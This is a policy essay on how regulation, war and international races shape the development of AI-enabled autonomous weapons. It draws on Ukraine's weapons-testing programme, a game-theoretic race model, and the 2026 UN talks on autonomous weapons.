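Ukraine offers the best evidence on whether foreign companies go where approval is quick. In July 2025 its defence technology cluster, Brave1, opened a programme called "Test in Ukraine". Desmarais (2025) reported in *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine* that the programme would accept prototypes of drones, electronic warfare systems and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target to crash into. A company can run its own trials with access to front-line users, or leave the trials to Brave1 and get a report, according to Digital State, a Ukrainian government website. Diehl, the German maker of the IRIS-T air defence system, was the first participant and tested a ground robot.

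Kohanets (2025) reported in *Ukraine's Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms to Trial Drones* that Brave1 had 45 applications by 11 August 2025, less than a month after the launch. By the following May, hundreds of companies had applied, according to technewsforg33ks' *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026).

Quick approval is part of Ukraine's appeal to companies testing weapons. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, told a conference that companies in Ukraine don't have to wait months for testing permits. He was promoting the programme, but the claim is plausible because the government needs the weapons. Ukraine still has rules, and the programme guides companies through import procedures and data protection.

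Companies also get things in Ukraine that no change in the law at home could give them. Brave1 introduces them to soldiers who have fought with similar equipment and can suggest changes. Some firms receive data from use at the front and can then tell buyers that their product is combat-proven. Occam Industries, a British start-up, brought drone software that worked in early tests, but the European-made equipment carrying it turned out to be a poor fit for the front line, a problem that a faster permit in Britain would not have revealed.

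Ukraine is also a customer. Its defence ministry and Brave1 tested automatic guidance modules from seven companies against moving ground targets, partly to decide which to buy, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.

Foreign companies seem to be drawn to Ukraine most by combat conditions, then by the prospect of sales, and then by light rules. If the war ended and Ukraine kept its fast permits, they would lose the soldiers' advice, the combat record and most of the orders, and few would have much reason to come. If the war went on and permits became slower, many would probably wait and come anyway. This ranking is a judgment, since no survey has asked the applicants to rank their motives.

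Strictly regulated countries have encouraged their companies to test defence technology in Ukraine. On 1 July 2026 the European aerospace group Airbus (2026) signed an agreement to test its defence technology through "Test in Ukraine". The EU also runs a joint programme with Ukraine for defence innovators, and six companies received awards in Kyiv for completing its first phase, according to the European Defence Agency's *BraveTech EU*.

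Companies also worry about their reputations. RANE warned in 2024 that companies testing AI in contentious conflicts such as Israel's war in Gaza could face boycotts and lose contracts elsewhere. Western companies could present their work in Ukraine as a defence of democracy, but a government with equally light rules and an unpopular war would find it harder to attract them.

### Factories abroad

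Outside war zones, companies mostly go where the buyers are. In November 2025 the American firm Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, announced a joint venture with the Emirati group EDGE to build a drone called Omen in the UAE. The Emirates agreed to buy the first 50. The country offered capital and a local partner. The deal may also have been easier to make because no elected parliament controls the defence budget, but that has little to do with AI law.

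Anduril has done much the same in Australia. RANE reported in 2024 that the company wanted a factory there for Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine in which the Australian government had invested. In September 2025 Australia committed A$1.7 billion to a fleet of them. Anduril went there even though Australia has published its procedure for the legal review of new weapons, which few countries have done. Australia publishes far more about its limits on military AI than the other country Anduril went to, but the government was paying in both.

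Arms-export law gives companies a stronger reason to build abroad, because it determines which customers they can sell to. Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia in late 2018, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The German company Rheinmetall owned a bomb factory in Sardinia, which could keep supplying the Saudis under Italian licences until Italy suspended them in 2019, less than a year after the German halt. Rheinmetall had bought the factory years earlier, so it wasn't trying to escape the German decision, but owning it softened the effect.

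American firms have less room to avoid regulation by developing weapons abroad. American export law covers technical knowledge as well as finished weapons, and it applies to American citizens wherever they are. An American engineer who helps an Emirati company design a guided missile needs permission from the US government, whether they meet in Los Angeles or Abu Dhabi. A company could avoid these rules only by using foreign engineers and foreign technology throughout, which could be hard to find.

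This makes the third premise doubtful for most small permissive states. RANE expects AI workers to move to richer, more innovative countries, which would leave poorer ones short of engineers as well as data and compute. The Gulf states can pay foreigners to come, but they get their best chips under American licences. China has engineers and money but is short of advanced chips and combat data. Ukraine has combat data and skilled engineers but depends heavily on its allies for money.

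### Drones that spread by export and copying

Weapons spread between countries. Russia imported Iran's Shahed attack drones in 2022 and then began producing them itself as the Geran. According to a transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), American forces first used one-way attack drones in combat in the war with Iran, firing the LUCAS, which engineers had developed by reverse-engineering the Shahed 136. A design from a heavily sanctioned country thus entered one of the world's most elaborate procurement systems.

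The basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. A cheap airframe and a way of using it in large numbers therefore spread without any need for AI. The case for the fourth premise is strong for drones in general but weaker for weapons that choose their own targets.

Evidence of autonomous targeting in combat is scarce and hard to verify. UN investigators reported on the use of Turkey's Kargu drone in Libya but did not establish that it had killed anyone on its own. Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, reportedly includes AI targeting. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The drone's software ran on an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer sold commercially for uses such as civilian robots. If the account is right, Russia built the weapon with American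 technology despite US efforts to block its access to such parts.

Each of these accounts comes from someone with an interest in how autonomous the weapon appears. Manufacturers gain from exaggerating its autonomy, armies under criticism gain from denying it, and enemies gain from making it sound sinister. Video rarely helps, because drone footage looks much the same whether a pilot or a program picked the target. Ukraine's defence ministry says successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold in less than a year, but gives no starting number. It also says a person still decides on each strike.

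An exported AI weapon may also work less well in the importing country. RANE expects systems for the sea and air to spread first, because those environments vary less than land does. Retraining a ground system for another climate is slow and expensive, and a poor country may decide it isn't worth it. RANE suggests that a country that does invest may share its systems with neighbours that have similar terrain.

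### Models that anyone can download

Customs officers can't stop the download of a model whose weights are public the way they can stop a crate of drones. An army can fine-tune such a model to recognise tanks and run it on a cheap computer, so public models are probably the easiest way for weapons makers outside the leading countries to get AI.

Public weights also weaken the link between permissive law and military advantage, because countries with strict laws can download the same models. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* lists two military language systems that developers had demonstrated by 2024. Chinese researchers built ChatBIT on Meta's Llama in breach of its licence, and the American company Scale AI built Defense Llama for the Pentagon from the same family of models. Breaching the licence did not give the Chinese researchers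 a better model than the Americans had.

Downloading a model doesn't prove that it will work in a particular war. The same paper warns that if developers train a model on many landscapes, including the tropics, but test and adjust it only in Europe, it may do badly in the tropics. The fault can be hard to notice because nobody can fully inspect how the network reaches its answers. Proper testing takes ranges, target vehicles and time, and a permissive state that lacks these gains nothing from having no rule that requires them.

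### War, demand and law

A critic could argue that wars and paying customers explain which countries field AI weapons, and that law hardly matters. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* allows a rough check of this claim, because it lists 26 AI-enabled or uncrewed military systems and gives the status of each, using public information from 2019 to 2024.

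| Country | Systems listed | Already deployed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 5 |
| Russia | 4 | 4 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| Iran | 2 | 2 |
| Israel | 1 | 1 |
| Turkey | 1 | 1 |
| Ukraine | 1 | 1 |
| Estonia | 1 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 0 |

Russia, Iran, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine have all fought in recent years, and all nine of their listed systems are in use. China has the largest stock of data and publishes few limits on its army, but none of its three listed systems is in use. Estonia, an EU member and a party to Additional Protocol I, has one listed system, the THeMIS ground robot, which has been used in Ukraine.

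The pattern fits the critic's view, but the list is weak evidence. The paper gives selected examples, not a full count. China is more secretive than most countries, so it may have fielded systems that outsiders haven't seen. War also draws public attention to weapons, because journalists photograph the wreckage, and this makes the countries fighting look more advanced. Some entries, such as Iran's Mohajer-6, are drones that a crew flies from the ground, with little known use of AI.

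Russia and Ukraine are a better comparison because they are fighting the same war. Russia opposes binding limits on autonomous weapons and has more money, yet Meier credits Ukraine with adapting faster and attributes this to organisation. More than 500 Ukrainian manufacturers make drones, soldiers modify them at the front, and by 2024 Ukraine had used over 300 models. Russia's more centralised process could not change as quickly. If permissive law were the main cause of faster development, Russia should have adapted faster.

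The best reply is that war speeds up weapons development partly through law. Ukraine approves permits faster because it is at war, so some of the apparent effect of war is the effect of faster approval. That seems right, and it means that law does contribute. But a country at peace that copied Ukraine's permits would get only this part of the benefit, without the daily feedback or the urgency that makes officers accept new methods.

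Countries with extensive rules have also built autonomous weapons for decades. Since 1980, the US Navy has protected ships with the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with an automatic mode for attacks too fast for its crew to handle. New American projects go much further. The Army plans to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and supply boats to field them by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Rules have influenced which weapons these countries build first and how closely they supervise them, but haven't stopped them from developing autonomous weapons.

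### When testing saves time

A stronger objection is that good standards speed up the adoption of weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that certifying a system before the contract gives the army and Congress shared evidence about where they can trust it and where it is likely to fail. Horowitz similarly expects review to increase soldiers' confidence in weapons they might otherwise hesitate to use.

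Learning about a weapon's faults in combat can be deadly, as it was with the Patriot, an air defence system that can fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later recommended giving operators more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training while the system was in service.

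The 50-week example helps to show when skipping a review is worth it. Scrapping the reviews saves ten weeks. Suppose that a serious failure in the field sends the drone back for new development and testing, which take 25 weeks, and that scrapping the reviews raises the probability of such a failure by p. Skipping them saves time on average if

25p < 10

or in other words if p is below 40 percent. By this measure the permissive state does well, because few reviews catch that many disasters. But if the army also grounds the drone for a year after an accident, the failure costs 77 weeks, and skipping pays only if p is below 13 percent. The calculation also leaves out the dead.

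Accidents can lose an army access to allied territory as well as time. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the order to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Gallego (2026) warned that compressed testing could lead to friendly fire or kill civilians in allied countries, which might then close their bases or airspace to American forces. An adversary could also try to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too soon. The letter gives no example of this happening. The danger is greater for the United States, which relies on other countries' territory more than any other power, than for a state that fights only on its own soil.

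Washington has nonetheless reduced independent testing. The Pentagon's testing office cut the list of programmes it oversees to 152, from more than 200 previously, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. One of those removed is the Army's new XM7 rifle. Greg Williams of the Center for Defense Information, a watchdog, compared this to the early days of the M16, which the Army rushed to Vietnam in the 1960s and which jammed in combat. The services still run their own trials, so the change removes only an outside check.

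The officials in charge of the new American drone programmes say they will keep the important tests. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the work on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, wrote in an October 2026 letter that competitions, exercises and combat would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Cutting paperwork while keeping these tests is sensible if the officials stick to it, because paperwork can delay a weapon without improving it, while a trial against a jammer shows engineers what to fix. However, combat is a dangerous place to discover faults, and West and Strasiser count it as one of the tests.

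The case for testing small drones quickly is strong. Ukrainian drones made of commercial parts can cost less than $1,000, and one that misses its target still leaves a recording. In a 2025 memo, Hegseth told the services to treat small drones as consumables, like ammunition, and to log their data every day so that engineers could retrain the software overnight. A long review of each version would cost more than most of the failures it prevented. But these drones carry explosives, and soldiers have to handle them. The Daily Beast's *Secret memo calls out Pentagon Pete for drone mishaps* describes an internal Army memo suggesting that the rush to field them had already created safety risks for the troops.

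## Races between states and attempts to agree on limits

American officials justify accepting such risks mainly by saying that rival countries are moving fast. If that reasoning is common, loose rules in one country can lead another to loosen its own without any contact between the two governments.

Suppose country A stops reviewing each update to the targeting software in its drones. Generals in country B conclude that A's drones will now adapt within a day while theirs take eleven, so they ask their minister to drop B's reviews too. Once the minister agrees, A's generals can point to B whenever someone proposes bringing the old rule back. This can happen even if faster updates have never helped either side win a battle. A false report about A would have the same effect, because B's minister acts on what they believe A's rules are, and armies keep many of those rules secret.

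Loose rules can spread in other ways. Companies may move their work to the laxer country, and exported drones bring one army's methods to others. Customary international law develops from what states do and accept as lawful. If several large armies used weapons that chose human targets on their own and few governments protested, lawyers would find it harder to argue that existing law forbids them.

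### A race between two countries

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this kind of pressure. They designed it for a race to build the first very powerful AI, but thought it could apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, n teams compete to build an AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner builds its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

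A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choices.

Take two countries, with µ and e both equal to 1, and assume that neither knows how capable either side is, including itself. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was realistic, because researchers know their own resources but not how hard the problem is.) Both start at a safety level of 0.9. If one cuts to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, from 50 to 51 percent. Winning is worth 0.9 to it, so the cut gains about 0.009. The cost is a one-point higher risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, or 0.005. The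 cut pays, so both countries keep cutting. At a safety level of 0.5 the gain has shrunk to 0.005, the same as the cost, and they stop. The general formula is

s = µ/(en)

with s = 1 whenever µ is at least en.

The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each country's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had kept full precautions, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.5, with no risk of disaster. Neither can reach that outcome alone. If one country returns to full safety while the other stays at 0.5, the careful one wins only one race in eight, its expected payoff halves to 0.125, and the chance of disaster falls only to 44 percent.

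### Rivals, enmity and information

The table gives the chance of disaster when one thing in this example changes at a time.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each country knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five countries instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability counts for twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

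More rivals usually make the race more dangerous. With five countries, each has only a one in five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by cutting precautions. But if each country knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra rivals reduce the risk, because the most capable of many countries is probably strong enough to win without cutting precautions.

Lower enmity always reduces the risk because losing to a rival matters less. The two zeros in the table are borderline cases in which a cut is not quite worthwhile.

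In the model, the risk of disaster is lowest when countries know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A country that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Suppose every country's capabilities are known to all, enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.3 without losing its lead, because the runner-up could overtake it only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain. With a smaller lead, the leader would choose a lower safety level.

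### Where weapons differ from the model

Competition in military AI is rarely settled by a single win. Ukraine and Russia keep changing their drones' software, and the side that falls behind in one round still has its weapons and can catch up in the next. A state that is second to field a new targeting system may be at a disadvantage for only a few months, whereas in the model the second side loses everything that depended on winning.

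In a military AI race, the losers' precautions also matter, because armies that come second still build their weapons. A carelessly built drone can kill civilians whether or not its owner leads the race, so several careless armies could cause more accidents in total than one.

Two other differences from the model reduce the pressure to cut corners. In the model a disaster is equally bad for everyone, but a faulty weapon often hits its own side first, as the Patriot missile system did in 2003, so an army has its own reason to test. Testing can also speed up adoption by giving soldiers confidence in a weapon, whereas in the model more safety always means less speed. Neither incentive does much to protect foreign civilians.

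The model is therefore a better guide to the direction of the pressure than to its strength. It fits best if one breakthrough could give a country a decisive and lasting lead over all others, and people disagree most about whether that is possible.

### What officials say about their rivals

American officials of both parties have argued this way. Abiri quotes President Biden's farewell address of January 2025, in which Biden warned that AI needed safeguards but insisted that America, not China, must lead its development. Later that month David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model had proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order on AI. Sacks argued that the order had held American companies back without regard to whether China would do the same. But Trump had revoked it on the day DeepSeek released the model, so Sacks was using the release to justify a decision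 already made. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons.

Trump said at the UN in September 2026 that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits and cooperation and accused some major powers of trying to keep their technological superiority through monopoly.

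Chinese leaders talk about AI in competitive terms at home. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In 2023 the Chinese ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that AI could change how countries fight, and urged states not to use it to seek military hegemony.

European officials tend to describe the pressure as a dilemma. In April 2025 the European Commission announced that it wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI, and stressed competitiveness. In February 2026 Reuters reported that Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, had compared the military problem to a prisoner's dilemma. He said governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted.

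These statements show that officials use the argument, but not that it drives their decisions. Companies that want lighter rules have reason to encourage it, and politicians may use it to defend choices they would have made anyway. No public record shows one government relaxing a particular rule on military AI because another had just relaxed its own. The United States has deregulated while China kept binding rules on civilian AI, so fear of a rival's progress probably matters more than the rival's laws.

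### Abiri's case against cutting safeguards

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri accepts that AI matters to national security and asks whether deregulation improves that security. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that the security gained from each extra month of speed outweighs any risk that oversight would remove. According to Abiri, this view depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that safeguards slow development substantially, and that being first adds more security than the lack of safeguards takes away.

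Abiri cites China's rapid progress as evidence that a lead in AI does not last. During 2024 the American advantage on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, and on a mathematics test from 24.3 to 1.6. China caught up even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment that year, against China's $9.3 billion. If a lead disappears within months, a country that gave up safeguards to get it is left with a permanent risk after the benefit has ended.

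On the second assumption, Abiri borrows examples from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent. After the US Congress introduced fees in 1992 to fund drug reviews and later added faster procedures, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Abiri's counterexample is the American banking law of 2010, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. These comparisons support well-funded reviews with clear deadlines, which the Pentagon could apply to weapons, but they don't show that the benefits of every safeguard outweigh its burdens.

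The third assumption concerns dangers that spread. Abiri expects deregulation first to worsen cyberattacks and machine-written propaganda, then to help more people make biological weapons, and eventually to produce AI that nobody controls. A rival that copies an American system a few months later also gets its dangers. If each country responds by cutting its own safeguards, all become more exposed. Abiri calls this "mutually assured deregulation", a play on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine in which each side could destroy the other.

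Those who fear falling behind can reasonably reply that even a short lead can last for years if the leader keeps advancing. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and that gap could matter a great deal if a war began while it lasted. Abiri also cites a 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that an early leader in AI gains compounding advantages. However, the American lead owes a lot to compute, and nobody has shown that cutting safeguards widened it.

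Their second answer is that restraint by one country achieves little. Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries who don't share American values. The race model gives this some support, since the country that returned to full safety alone halved its payoff and barely reduced the risk. But both countries in that example do better if they hold back together, so the fear of falling behind is an argument against limits that bind only one side.

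### The talks in Geneva

Governments have tried to agree on shared limits mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols each restrict a type of weapon that can cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work on possible elements of an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text affirms the need for human control and judgment, and restricts systems that can't comply with international law. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The group removed references to the design and development of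 weapons, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Still, 76 states now supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, more than half of its total.

The wider UN membership was less divided. On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, voted on a resolution calling for negotiations. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, 163 states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The resolution doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate.

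The convention's review conference, which takes place every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. The main positions were these:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Negotiate a binding agreement within a year | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama |
| Spend five years on a non-binding agreement | United States |
| Prefer a non-binding agreement | Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey |
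| Willing to consider a new protocol | China, Iran, Ukraine and others |
| Actively resist a mandate to negotiate | Russia |

The table simplifies some of these positions. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* cites a Reuters report that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposing the plan. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, relaying The Guardian, lists European and NATO states among those open to a protocol but also names Britain, France and Germany as opponents of new binding law. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that France was trying to win support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, which may explain part of the overlap.

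China's position is the least clear. It says it favours a binding agreement "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that this ambiguity is calculated. China can look more cooperative than the United States without accepting any limits for now, and Russia's resistance spares it from having to choose.

### What the two-year mandate says

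Russia slowed the conference from the first day, when it objected to the presence of observers such as the EU and campaign groups. Delegates had to hold much of the week's discussion informally behind closed doors. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes Russia's use of the same method at the convention's annual meeting that year. The talks ended shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

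The UN talks ended with a two-year mandate for a group of experts to "elaborate, by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028 and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Negotiating implies that the parties intend to conclude a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had asked for an immediate mandate to negotiate, called it a missed opportunity.

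The 2021 review conference had ended in much the same way. It told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which specialists said was not a mandate to work on a binding law, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. The new mandate goes further because it calls for an instrument, sets a date and puts the question of legal force on the agenda, but it doesn't remove the obstacle that stopped the previous attempts.

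That obstacle is the consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no party objects. One government can therefore block the other 127, or make them weaken a text until it accepts it. On the last night, a diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied that "nobody's innocent", suggesting that other countries were behind Russia, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. A government that dislikes the idea of negotiations can let Russia take the blame. The rule's advantage is that it keeps the countries with the most important armies in the talks, because they know that nobody can outvote them.

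The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has not produced a new law regulating a weapon in 30 years, The Guardian noted. Its newest protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. The UN General Assembly can decide by majority, but its resolutions are rarely binding. In November 2026 one of its committees voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to adopt a Russian draft resolution on sharing AI technology. According to CNews, the text explicitly excludes military uses, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

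Majorities can also hide disagreement about the details. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that in 2025 the Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems that include AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with the United States, Russia, Britain and France against. The American and Chinese presidents had publicly endorsed human control of nuclear decisions in 2024, so the four countries may have objected mainly to other parts of the text, which describes the arrangement as temporary until all nuclear weapons are gone.

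### Voluntary declarations

Non-binding promises are easier to agree on. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have since endorsed. They promise, among other things, to conduct legal reviews of weapons, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, to test systems throughout their lives and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration, and nobody checks whether the states that have done so comply.

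That month, the Netherlands and South Korea convened the first in a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, in The Hague.

| Summit | Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
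| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Twenty principles | 35 of the 85 states attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The principles agreed in A Coruña include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed them. Some delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about relations between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitate.

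Even without enforcement, these texts have some use because they give officers in different armies a common vocabulary, and a minister who has signed one can expect questions after an accident. But support has shrunk while the technology has spread, and the two countries with the strongest AI industries have dropped out. A promise that a state can break without penalty also does little to reassure a rival that already expects cheating.

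### Checking software

A binding treaty would reassure rivals only if each could check that the others were keeping it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a total of 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Missiles are easier to check than AI software because they are large and replacing them takes a factory.

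Software is much easier to hide. Two otherwise identical drones may differ only in a program setting that determines whether a pilot must approve each strike. A soldier can load the permitted version before inspectors arrive and the forbidden one after they leave. To detect this, inspectors would have to study the code and monitor updates. No army would want to allow that, because a rival that knows how a drone recognises tanks also knows how to disguise tanks from it.

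An army could log who approved each strike so that investigators could later reconstruct the decision. This is one reason it matters that the experts' report lost the word "traceable" in September. But the army would keep the logs itself and could alter them, unless it used tamper-resistant equipment that its rivals trusted.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggest intrusive inspections, limits on the physical features of weapons and controls on AI hardware. Physical limits look the most promising for drones. A treaty could ban certain warheads on small drones or cap the number of drones that one vehicle can launch. Inspectors could see a violation without reading code, though such rules would also restrict drones that people control. Limits on computing hardware make more sense for very large models, which need data centres visible to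 satellites, than for drones, whose targeting software can run on a cheap computer that anyone can buy.

The race model suggests that inspections revealing how capable each side is could make a close race more dangerous, because the leader would learn that its rival is just behind. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. Ideally, inspections would reveal a weapon's precautions without revealing its performance, but the two are hard to separate when inspectors need to know how well the weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

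Some bans have held with hardly any verification. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, yet armies have largely avoided these weapons. An army would gain little by cheating on that ban, but one that cheated on a ban on autonomous weapons might gain a great deal, particularly where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot.

### What the landmine treaty achieved without the major powers

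If consensus can't produce a treaty, willing states can write one elsewhere, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the restrictions on mines but did not ban them, so Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate separately. Fourteen months later, in December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Convention. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch answered the American proposal for a five-year process on autonomous weapons by noting that governments can agree a treaty in 15 months. Another group of states banned cluster munitions outside the CCW in 2008.

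The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the mine ban, but the countries that did have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost stopped. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by campaigners for the ban, recorded about 25 casualties a day from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about 9 a day in 2013.

The ban may also have influenced countries outside it. American forces have used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991. The treaty doesn't fully explain this, since the United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, before the treaty existed. But the treaty made using them again more embarrassing in front of allies who had joined.

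Russia's use of mines in Ukraine then exposed the treaty's weakness. It is the clearest recent case of one state's unrestricted use of a weapon changing other states' rules. Russian forces have mined large parts of Ukraine since 2022. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines, although Ukraine belongs to the treaty, and in 2025 Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Casualties had risen again to about 17 a day by 2024.

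A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers would face the same test as the mine ban, probably with fewer advantages. Campaigners could photograph a mine and count its victims, but they can rarely prove that a program chose the target of a particular strike. Mines were also a minor weapon for rich armies by 1997, whereas the Pentagon wants to spend tens of billions of dollars on drones and autonomy.

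The mine ban is a more encouraging precedent for a narrower agreement. An anti-personnel mine is a crude autonomous weapon, since the victim sets it off and nobody chooses that person as the target. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty would still let an army use autonomous weapons with predictable effects against tanks, missiles and drones. It would therefore place fewer demands on the countries on Russia's border, which have just shown how quickly they will leave a treaty they think endangers them.
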